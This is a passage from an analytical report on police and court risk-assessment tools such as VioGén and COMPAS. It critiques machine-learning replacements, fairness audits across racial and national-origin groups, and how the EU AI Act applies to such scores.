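| VioGén, cautious | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| VioGén, medium cautious | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.18 |

The paper's main text compares 1.59 for nearest centroid with 1.18 for VioGén, a gain of 35%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 1.59 is an average over ten trials inside the training data, after a search for the settings that gave the highest police protection. Another version of the model scored 1.535 in those trials and 1.48 on the held-out cases, so some drop is likely. VioGén's best score was also higher, at 1.28. On the held-out cases, the gain is 16%. The journal version, *Hybrid machine learning methods for risk assessment in gender-based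 crime* (González Prieto, Bru Espino and colleagues, 2022), reports an improvement of "up to a 25%", which fits a comparison of 1.595 with 1.28.

Even 16% is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried 95 combinations of settings across the four methods and picked the best by F1 for High on the held-out cases, so those cases were no longer an independent test. They also calculated the VioGén scores with weights from the 2017 study, although the Interior Ministry had since introduced VPR5.0.

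The random forests performed worse than the old score, but this is weak evidence about random forests in general. The best ones in the table had only one tree, so they did not combine votes from many trees. The researchers had chosen settings by F1 for the High class, which a forest of 500 trees would almost never predict.

An F1 of 0.14 is low in absolute terms. The paper doesn't give the precision and recall behind it, but if the model identified half of the High cases, its precision would be 8%, or about eleven women wrongly rated High for every one rated High correctly.

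The comparison also doesn't have both instruments flag the same number of people, a control the previous section called for. VioGén rates fewer than one active case in a hundred as high or extreme, and none of the four conversions counts its medium level as High, so its recall for High was almost certain to be low. Lowering the cut-off on the old score until it flagged as many women as nearest centroid did would have shown whether the new weights rank women better or the new model only flags more of them.

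### Scoring rules that ignore the form

A quick way to check a measure is to apply it to rules that use no information. Rating every case at the maximum risk would not give "perfect police protection" by González-Prieto and colleagues' own formula, although they write that it would. Recall for High would be 1 and F1 for Low would be 0. Precision for No would be undefined, because the rule rates nobody No, and software usually counts that as 0. The total would then be 1.0, which is less than any version of VioGén scored.

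A small change to that rule makes it much more successful. Suppose the police picked one woman in a hundred at random, rated her No, and rated everyone else High. About 80% of the women rated No would suffer no further assault, because 80% of all women in the Quijano-Sánchez data had no new incident. The table gives approximate scores at that rate.

| Rule | Police protection | Weighted F1 | Resource overload |
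|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone No | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Everyone High | 1.00 | near 0 | 0.4 or more |
| One in 100 No at random, the rest High | 1.79 | 0.02 | about 0.4 or more |

The random rule scores higher than nearest centroid on police protection, and would in any caseload where more than about 60% of women are not assaulted again. A high score on this measure therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything from the form. Weighted F1 has the opposite fault, since a rule that protects nobody would score 0.71, higher than any method in the study.

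The last column is the researchers' second measure, which does expose the random rule. It counts the cases that a model rates too high:

overload = [a + τb + (1 + τ)c] / [2M(1 + τ)]

Here a is the number of "No" cases rated "Low", b the number of "Low" cases rated "High", c the number of "No" cases rated "High", and M the total number of cases. The penalty τ is the extra work of moving a woman from "Low" to "High", relative to the work of moving her from "No" to "Low". Nearest centroid scored between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on τ. It created less unnecessary work than VioGén when τ was small and slightly more when τ was above about 0.5.

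The researchers leave it to each police force to measure τ, but VioGén's old review deadlines allow a rough estimate. A case with no appreciable risk needed about 4 reviews a year, a low-risk case 6 and a high-risk case 52. Moving from none to low adds 2 reviews and moving from low to high adds 46, so τ would be about 23. If the middle level is medium risk, with 12 reviews a year, instead of low risk, τ would be about 5. On either estimate, the learned model would have given the police more unnecessary work than the old score did. The extra work may have been worthwhile, but the study can't show that VioGén would have protected fewer women for the same effort.

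### Adding the history of a case

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues studied the VPER, the follow-up form, using 252,689 forms from their 44,655 cases. José Luis González-Álvarez of the Interior Ministry worked on both this study and the nearest-centroid study. The best model used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that it would have corrected more than 25% of the cases that VioGén under-protected.

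The model predicts the "optimal" protection level. If there was no new incident before the next review, the optimal level is the one the officer assigned. If there was one, it is the lowest level that would have required a review before the incident. For example, if a woman was rated low and attacked ten days later, her optimal level was high, because police review high-risk cases within seven days.

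The researchers trained the model on different sets of information, which lets readers separate the effect of the new method from that of the new information.

| Method and information | Matches the optimal level | Falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén | 80.6% | 15.5% |
| Learned model, form only | 78.8% | 15.5% |
| Form, plus ages, police force and local population | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| Form, plus case history | 81.1% | 11.7% |
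| All of these | 81.2% | 11.5% |

When given only the answers on the form, the learned model under-protected as many women as VioGén did and was less accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from the history of the case, including changes in each answer since the last form, the number of earlier forms, and the protection levels officers had previously assigned.

The history of assigned levels may have helped the model predict officers' decisions rather than risk. The optimal level is defined as the level the officer chose unless something goes wrong, so the two matched on 92% of forms. A model can therefore do well on this target by predicting what the officer will decide, and an officer's last decision is a good guide to the next one.

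In the researchers' tables, VioGén assigned a level below the optimal one on 39,269 forms, but only 19,077 forms were followed by a new incident showing that the officer's level had been too low. So on at least 20,192 forms, VioGén counts as having under-protected the woman only because the officer chose a higher level and no later incident showed that level to be too low. The researchers conclude that their model could have prevented 10,222 cases of repeat violence, but that number is the difference between the two systems' counts of forms below the optimal level. Many of those forms involved no new violence, and where there was new violence, a higher level would not always have prevented it.

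Recent incidents help predict new ones. Among women whom officers had rated low risk, another incident occurred before the next review in 15.1% of cases where there had been one since the last form, and in 4.6% of cases where there had not. But the VPER already asks about new incidents, so VioGén had that information too. The study doesn't separate the effect of changing answers from the effect of past police decisions, and an agency considering the model would want to know how much each contributes.

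There are two other reasons to be cautious about the learned model. Of the 4,738 forms whose optimal level was extreme, it identified 823, while VioGén identified 1,338. The learned model rated 2,781 of the 4,738 medium or lower, at least two levels too low. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets at random and don't mention keeping all of a woman's forms in the same set. With almost six forms per case, the model may have been trained on some of a woman's forms and tested on others.

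### Short formulas against COMPAS

For COMPAS, researchers have mostly asked whether a model can do as well with much less information. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to the Broward County records. It used seven facts about each defendant, and its predictions of reoffending were right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). A version using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people recruited online, whose predictions were right 62% of the time on average.

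Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 of the defendants. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and their own formula, which used five facts, was right 68% of the time. The difference is 30 people, too few to show that either method is much better.

COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-question scale on the same sample, which can exaggerate accuracy through over-fitting. Over-fitting is a serious danger for a model with hundreds of inputs, but a formula with two inputs has only three numbers to fit, and thousands of defendants are plenty to fit them. The company's complaint that nobody had tested the scale outside the original data is stronger. A formula fitted to Broward County has an advantage there over a score developed elsewhere, and might lose it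 in another state. But an agency that replaces its score can get the same advantage by fitting the new one to its own records. The company also took the near tie as a sign that COMPAS works well.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) cite several earlier tests, including some on the Broward data, in which simple models based on age and past crimes were as accurate as complex ones. They note that a judge could memorise some of these models and apply them without a calculator. Their own simplest rule predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for anyone older, but they use it to examine fairness and don't claim that it matches other models on accuracy.

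Even when a short formula predicts only as well as a long one, it has a practical advantage. Rudin and colleagues point out that longer forms lead to more typing errors. If each answer had a 1% chance of being mistyped, 23% of people would have at least one error among the 26 answers that can affect the COMPAS violence score. With seven answers, the figure would be 7%.

Equal accuracy on arrests within two years doesn't prove that the extra questions are worthless, because most of them serve the needs scales and the share of correct predictions is a crude measure. Lin and colleagues found that COMPAS and their own formula were each right about violent rearrest 89% of the time, but a rule that predicts no violence from anyone is right just as often. They counted a score as predicting violence only if the estimated risk was above 50%, which is rare for violence. With ProPublica's lower cut-off,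 the same COMPAS scale was right 70% of the time.

The problem also affected another part of their study, which used LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) questionnaire records from two states. Giving their formula ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, barely changed the share of correct predictions. It improved the AUC because the formula could rank people more finely, even though almost everyone's predicted risk stayed below 50%.

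The LSI-R records also allow a comparison that the nearest-centroid study lacks, in which both instruments flag the same number of people. In the southwestern state, the half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest included 74% of the people who later returned to prison, and the half that the fitted formula ranked riskiest included 80%. In the midwestern state, the figures for rearrest were 62% and 66%. Because so few people reoffended, these gains amount to about 11 people in the southwestern state and 4 in the midwestern one. The formula used basic facts such as age and sex in addition to the LSI-R's ten factors, so some of the gain may come from those facts rather than from better weights.

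### What learning from data can add

Broader research on violence prediction gives little reason to expect a large gain from a more complex model. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of models too complex for people to follow directly. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. They are weak evidence for the large advantage they suggest over COMPAS and VioGén, because only three studies tested a model on data from another place or time, and the reviewers judged 31 to be at high risk of bias. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent events for each input, while the reviewers' standard for complex models is more than 20. With so few events, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. The review left out models that predict who will become a victim, so its figures apply only indirectly to VioGén.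 *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence that machine learning outperforms older crime-prediction methods "mixed" and finds that few agencies seem to use advanced versions.

British police use a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence), which *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists as a tool without AI. Turner, Medina and Brown applied machine learning to DASH records in 2019 and, by González-Prieto and colleagues' account, concluded that standard models were not suitable for assessing risk. González-Prieto and colleagues tried to refute that conclusion, but their results don't. Nearest centroid's lead depends on a measure on which a random rule can come out ahead, and the other three methods scored below VioGén on that measure.

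Refitting the weights of an old questionnaire therefore seems to add little when the old weights already came from a reasonable number of past cases, as VioGén's did. A learned model can improve more on the old score when the agency has relevant facts that the score ignores and enough recorded events to learn from. The best evidence for this is the VioGén follow-up study, although its model may partly have learned to predict police decisions.

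An agency can find out where an improvement comes from by changing one thing at a time. It can first refit the weights on the old questions, then add the new facts to a plain weighted sum, and then try a more complex model. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues tried simpler methods, including logistic regression, and found that gradient boosting did best, but they didn't publish the results for the other methods. If a weighted sum with case history predicted nearly as well, the police could get most of the improvement and still see the weight of every answer.

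## Auditing errors across groups

A learned model can make fewer errors overall than the old score and still make more errors about one group. A fairness audit checks for this by comparing error rates between groups, such as Black and white defendants, or women born in Spain and women born abroad. However, two groups can have similar rates of one type of error but very different rates of another. The best-known dispute over COMPAS arose this way, with both sides using the same records.

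### ProPublica and Northpointe

ProPublica split its Broward County records by race, using the sheriff's classifications, and counted any medium or high score as a flag. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
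| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among flagged people (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrest among unflagged people | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

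Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion, arguing that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and that the company's scales were equally accurate for both. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again, so a flag indicated nearly the same risk for both groups. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group, with a concordance of 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. The rebuttal by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, two academics and a court official, also found COMPAS well calibrated by race.

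Some of the arguments that followed were weaker than the original figures. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica correctly replied that flagging only high scores made the disparity worse, because Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. But ProPublica also calculated likelihood ratios (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. A flag raises those odds more for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

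ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same criminal history, charge level and later record. The coefficients of its regression show that this figure applies specifically to a man between 25 and 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no new arrest. His chance of a medium or high score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With ten earlier offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only a tenth. The disparity is real in both cases, but its relative size varies too much for 45% to describe defendants in general.

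Later work also found fault with Northpointe's position. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates two intervals for the difference in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants, and both exclude zero. On ProPublica's counts the difference is 3.8 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from about 0 to 8, so whether an audit finds a difference may depend on the method and on which records the auditor keeps. Northpointe's claim of equality was at best an approximation, but the gap doesn't support ProPublica's account either, since in those counts flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be rearrested than flagged white defendants.

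An audit can only find disparities between the groups it compares. The dispute over COMPAS was about race, so a larger failure of calibration between men and women got less attention. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants with a high score, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else.

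### Why both sides can be right

Northpointe measured how many people with a given score were arrested again, which is what a judge looking at a flagged defendant needs to know. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's analysis, which compared the scores received by people with the same outcome.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two answers constrain each other. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The group contains N × p people who reoffend, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

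true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

The PPV is the true positives divided by all the flags, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It holds for any score and any cut-off, because it only rearranges the counts. With the figures for Broward County, it reproduces both of ProPublica's false positive rates.

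| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both match. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. With the Broward base rates, its false positive rate would be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. This relationship guarantees some imbalance but doesn't determine its size or form, so it doesn't prove that COMPAS had to produce the exact gaps ProPublica found. Barenstein's correction to the data lowers the base rates, but the argument holds as long as they differ between the groups.

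An agency can choose which measure differs between groups. Chouldechova calculated that a score with a PPV of 59% for both groups could bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 28%. Alternatively, the agency could accept unequal PPVs. If the false positive rate were 32% and the false negative rate 37% in both groups, a flag would mean a 68% chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 56% for a white one. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases and notes that an agency could do it by setting different cut-offs for the two groups. The agency would then flag white defendants on weaker evidence than Black defendants.

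Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share z of the people with score z experience the event.
- Balance for the positive class: people who experience the event have the same average score in both groups.
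- Balance for the negative class: people who do not experience it also have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated in a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. That average is also a mixture of the average among people who experience the event, a, and the average among the rest, b:

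p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Rearranging this gives p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups, so p/(1 − p) must be the same too, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a = 1 and b = 0, where the score predicts every person's outcome correctly and with certainty. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms, so an agency can't avoid the problem by returning the decision to officers or judges.

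### What remains a choice

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one condition over another. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes that because there are so many competing definitions, the choice is often left to whoever designs the algorithm. That is a poor arrangement for a public agency, because the choice affects who is harmed by mistakes.

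Chouldechova illustrated the effect of unequal error rates with a simple sentencing rule, under which flagged defendants get the longest permitted penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant an extra year in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve 78 days more on average than white defendants who did not. A court that considers this disparity most important should audit the false positive rate, while one more worried about missed violence will look at the false negative rate. Chouldechova cites estimates in which a missed reoffender counts between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

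Much of the racial disparity in false positives remains among otherwise similar defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. Other answers that COMPAS counts, such as those about criminal associates, could explain some of the remaining gap. Error rates cannot settle whether it is just for a court to hold such answers against a defendant.

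An audit also cannot correct the outcome it relies on. Both sides in the Broward dispute used a new arrest as that outcome. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every row of ProPublica's table could be misleading.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has changed the practical advice in two ways. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the question of whether a score meets each condition with the question of how far it falls short. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, they proved that

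B + C = MSE × D

B adds up the gaps in average score between groups among people with the same outcome, and C adds up the gaps in outcome between groups among people with the same score. Both give more weight to outcomes or scores that are common and where both groups are well represented. MSE is the score's mean squared error, and D is one group's share of the people who experience the event minus its share of those who do not. In Broward County, Black defendants made up 66% of the people with a new arrest and 55% of those without one, so D is about 0.12.

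The agency can't change D by choosing a different model, but it can reduce the error. A more accurate model therefore leaves less total unfairness, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness between B and C. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness tools on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of disparity tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. This is a reason to look for better information before adjusting a weak model. The benefit may be small for COMPAS, since the short formulas that researchers tested against it were only slightly more accurate. The identity adds positive and negative gaps, so two large disparities can cancel out and produce a low total.

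A new model may not be calibrated across groups even if the score it replaces was. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four kinds of learned model for calibration between Black and white people. Logistic regression, random forests and linear discriminant analysis (a method that separates classes with a weighted sum) all had statistically significant violations. Gradient boosting did not, but that doesn't show it was calibrated. An agency that replaces a score known to be calibrated by race has to test the new model's calibration too, even if that model is as simple as logistic regression.

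### Foreign-born women in VioGén

A high COMPAS score can lead to detention, but a high VioGén level brings police protection, so VioGén's more harmful mistake is to rate a woman's risk too low. Martínez Garay and colleagues list the levels given to 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016 after reporting the man who killed them. VioGén had rated 40 of them as having no appreciable risk, 24 as low, 13 as medium and 4 as high. Killings were still more frequent at the high level, where 0.32% of cases in 2013 to 2015 ended in one, against 0.01% at the bottom level. But the lower levels held so many more women that most of the deaths occurred there. The same group of researchers has asked whether these mistakes affect women born outside Spain more.

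In a 2019 survey, 3.9% of foreign-born women in Spain said they had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner in the previous year, against 1.5% of Spanish-born women. Foreign-born women were also more likely to have reported violence to the authorities. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *I Jornadas de Investigación en Criminología*, therefore expected them to be over-represented at every VioGén level, especially the highest. They had no access to individual cases, so they divided the published counts for 2015 to 2021 by the number of women of each origin living in Spain.

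Among active cases, foreign-born women were more overrepresented at lower risk levels. Relative to population, they were 2.45 times as common as Spanish-born women among cases with no appreciable risk, 2.01 times as common at the low level, and 1.86 times as common at medium and above. They were also about three times as common among inactive cases, which the police no longer follow. Some of the women in inactive cases may have been tourists or migrants who left the country, but that can't explain the pattern in active cases.

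Dividing by resident population mixes how often women go to the police with how the police rate them when they do. Dividing the researchers' counts by active cases isolates the rating. The table adds those figures, calculated from the year-end counts, to the main results.

| | Born in Spain | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Active cases at medium risk or above, 2015–2021 | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Women killed after an earlier complaint, 2015–2021 | 43 | 41 |
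| The same, per million resident women | 2.48 | 12.88 |
| The same, per 10,000 active cases a year | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| New violence recorded within a year (ministry sample, 2019) | 18% | 9% |

The researchers emphasise that, relative to population, about five times as many foreign-born as Spanish-born women were killed after going to the police. The ratio is about 2.3 per active case, and about 1.7 when inactive cases are included. These ratios are rough because some of the women may have lived in Catalonia or the Basque Country, which use their own instruments. Even so, foreign-born women were less likely to be in the upper risk levels and more likely to be killed.

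Interior Ministry staff disputed that this showed a fault in VioGén. They gave the researchers a confidential sample of 32,466 assessments from March to December 2019, with a year of follow-up. New violence appeared in the records of 4,267 of the Spanish-born women and 812 of the foreign-born women, which gives the rates in the last row of the table. If those rates are accurate, a calibrated form should assign lower risk levels to foreign-born women. The staff also said the form records whether a woman is foreign but gives the answer no weight.

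The rates may be too low, however, because they count only violence that reached the police. Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest several reasons why a foreign-born woman might report once and not return. An undocumented woman can get a temporary residence permit as a victim of gender violence, but she can lose it and face expulsion if the criminal case fails. The man can also lose his permit if he is convicted, and she may feel responsible for that. Police officers told the researchers that some officials assume an undocumented woman who reports violence is lying to get a permit.

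A killing, by contrast, becomes known whether or not the woman went back to the police. The homicide figures are therefore the best evidence that the official rates understate the danger, but they don't prove it. VioGén's main form barely predicts homicide, so a group could face more lethal violence and still suffer less repeat violence of other kinds. The researchers add that judges, who order the strongest protection, may be responsible for some of the failure. They say their findings suggest possible indirect discrimination, which only the ministry's data could confirm. The findings concern the old system and don't carry over to the version that Spanish police began using in 2025.

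The researchers also wonder why the H-scale ignores a woman's origin, and whether adjusting for population would have made it a significant factor. Police apply the H-scale to women who have reported violence, so a factor belongs in it if it distinguishes the women who are killed from others who reported. Adjusting for population can't show that, because it compares the women killed with all women in Spain. A better test would use only killings that followed a complaint. This study has 84 of them, almost twice as many as the H-scale's developers had.

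The dispute matters for a replacement because a learned model would be fitted to the recorded rates, whether or not they are accurate. If foreign-born women under-report repeat attacks, a model trained on complaints will underestimate their risk. Deleting the question about origin may not prevent this, because answers about money, work or family support could indicate origin too. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies. With recorded base rates of 18% and 9%, an imperfect form that is calibrated for both groups can't also give them equal average scores both among women who are attacked again and among women who are not.

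### An audit without the data

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and free of charge, but the offer came to nothing. In 2021 Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived violence, began an "adversarial" audit, which an outside party carries out without access to the system. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) combines interviews with an analysis of homicides.

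For the homicides, Eticas used a public record of 1,000 killings kept by the governing body of Spain's judiciary. It selected the 126 killings from 2009 to 2019, in regions that use VioGén, in which the woman had reported the man. The record doesn't include VioGén risk levels, so Eticas used protection orders as a substitute. It counted a killing as a false negative if the woman had no order (71 cases), and as a true positive with insufficient protection if she had one (55 cases). This gives a recall, or sensitivity, of 44%. Recall was similar for Spanish women (43%) and foreign women (46%). The largest gap was between women with children, at 48% (48 of 100), and women without, at 29% (6 of 21).

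From this Eticas concluded that VioGén "systematically" assigned lower scores to women without children. The data can't support that claim. Judges issue protection orders, so a missing order might reflect a low VioGén level, a judge who disregarded a high one, or a woman who never asked for an order. Eticas itself acknowledges elsewhere in the audit that its figures capture the whole system, including the judge's decision. The numbers are also small. The gap is 19 percentage points, and a 95% interval for it runs from about −4 to 37, so chance could explain it. (The 44% difference in the audit's findings is the same gap divided by the overall recall.)

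A sample of killings also necessarily excludes women who survived, so Eticas couldn't calculate a false positive rate, a positive predictive value or calibration for any group. It couldn't compare the answers on a form with the resulting risk level either, or check whether officers raised the level more often for some women than for others.

The interviews produced evidence that an auditor could not have found in the ministry's database, even with full access. Eticas spoke to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. Several had answered the questions in shock, soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the interview and went to hospital. A woman of migrant origin said that police in one city refused her complaint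 and told her to go back to her country. She reported the man in another city, where VioGén rated her high risk. Eticas found the women through the foundation's network and says they aren't representative, so the percentages may not hold for all women in the system. The accounts still show how wrong answers can get into the form, and how a woman at high risk can be missing from the data because police refused her complaint.

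### Auditing a replacement

An agency replacing its risk score mainly needs to know whether the new model treats any group worse than the old score did. This is easier to determine than whether a score is fair, because the agency can run both on the same cases without settling every argument about how to define fairness.

The agency should decide which error matters most before anyone sees the results. With several error rates, many possible groups and a choice of cut-offs, someone looking for a reassuring or an alarming comparison will usually find one. The right choice depends on what happens to people after the score flags a case. Martínez Garay and colleagues argue that the same VioGén result can justify more police protection but not pre-trial detention, because a false alarm does much more harm when it leads to detention. A police force would therefore audit missed victims, while a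 court using the same score to detain people would audit false positives. The agency should also write down in advance which groups it will compare and how large a loss it would accept in any of them.

It should then compare the old score and the new model within each group, with both set to flag the same number of people overall. In the following invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 women suffer another assault.

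| | Majority group | Minority group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women assaulted again | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the old score | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Flagged by the new model | 540 (68%) | 100 (50%) | 640 (64%) |
| Newly flagged | 110 | 15 | 125 |
| No longer flagged | 50 | 35 | 85 |

The new model finds 40 more victims in total but 20 fewer in the minority group. An agency that looked only at the last column would adopt it. The last two rows show how many individual women the change affects. Despite the net gain, the new model would miss 85 women whom the old score would have flagged.

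The agency should list everyone whose risk level changes under the new model, group by group, and have experienced staff read a sample of the files. The women who move down deserve the most attention, since they would lose protection. The agency can't tell from their recorded outcomes whether the new model is right about them, because the protection they had may be the reason no further violence was recorded.

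Every estimate for a small group needs an interval. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, points out that the sample size that matters for sensitivity is the number of true cases in the smaller group, not the total number of people in it. In the example, the change in the minority group is −10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −17 to −3 after accounting for the pairing of the two instruments. If the group had only 20 victims, with two newly flagged and four no longer flagged, the change would still be −10 points, but the interval would run from about −34 to 14, which is compatible with either a severe decline or a clear improvement.

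Requiring evidence against harm is safer than accepting "no significant difference", which many audits would report in that case. If the agency has said it will accept a loss of at most three points in any group, the model passes only when the whole interval lies above −3. By that rule the model fails in the group with 200 victims, and the agency doesn't yet know whether it passes in the group with 20. The agency could then collect more cases, combine several years of records, or keep the old level as a minimum for that group.

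For common outcomes, an audit can gather enough cases. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten points takes roughly 90 true cases. At the rates in the ministry's sample, about 500 Spanish-born women or 1,000 foreign-born women would include that many, and the sample had many times more of both. This isn't possible for homicide, because there are too few cases. Eticas had 126 from ten years of killings in most of Spain to divide among all its groups, so the agency has to review each death individually.

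Finally, the agency should publish the results as counts, including the groups in which the new model did worse. ProPublica released its data, which allowed Chouldechova to explain the disparity and Barenstein to find a mistake that ProPublica's critics had repeated. The Spanish ministry keeps VioGén's data and algorithm secret, citing the risk of hacking and of people gaming the form. Martínez Garay and colleagues add the need to protect personal information, but note that Catalonia has published thousands of anonymised records from RisCanvi, the risk tool in its prisons, without a breach of privacy or security. A table showing how many victims each instrument found and missed, among women born in Spain and women born abroad, would reveal much less than those records. The ministry could probably have produced one from the sample it showed the researchers in confidence.

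## When replacing a model brings new legal duties

An agency that has tested and audited a learned model may still have to meet legal requirements before using it. Some of these depend on the kind of model, so replacing an old score can subject the agency to rules that didn't apply before. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and attaches most of its duties to uses it classes as high-risk. The Act applies to Spain's Interior Ministry but not to the American courts and prisons that use COMPAS. It would apply to a European court that adopted a similar tool.

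The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

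The European Commission's official guidance, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), is still provisional and is not binding. The law firm Jones Day expected a final version before the duties start (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### Is the score an AI system?

The Act applies only to AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission notes that not all automated decision-making software meets this definition. A recital (an explanatory note at the front of the Act) excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

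A questionnaire with weights that experts chose by judgement would fit that exclusion. VioGén is harder to place. Its designers set the weights using statistics and the cut-offs using experts' grades, then fixed both. When an officer completes the form, the software only adds up points and compares the total with the cut-offs, which suggests that it is carrying out a human rule. A critic could reply that people did not write the whole rule, because the weights came from data. The Commission doesn't settle the matter in its draft. It calls domestic violence risk tools a "classic example" of one high-risk use, but assumes in that example that the tool is an AI system.

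A tool can also be an AI system even if it was never trained on data. The amended Act has a separate data rule for high-risk systems that involve no training, and its new list of AI technologies includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have written down. So the ministry could not rely solely on VioGén's lack of training to argue that the tool was not an AI system.

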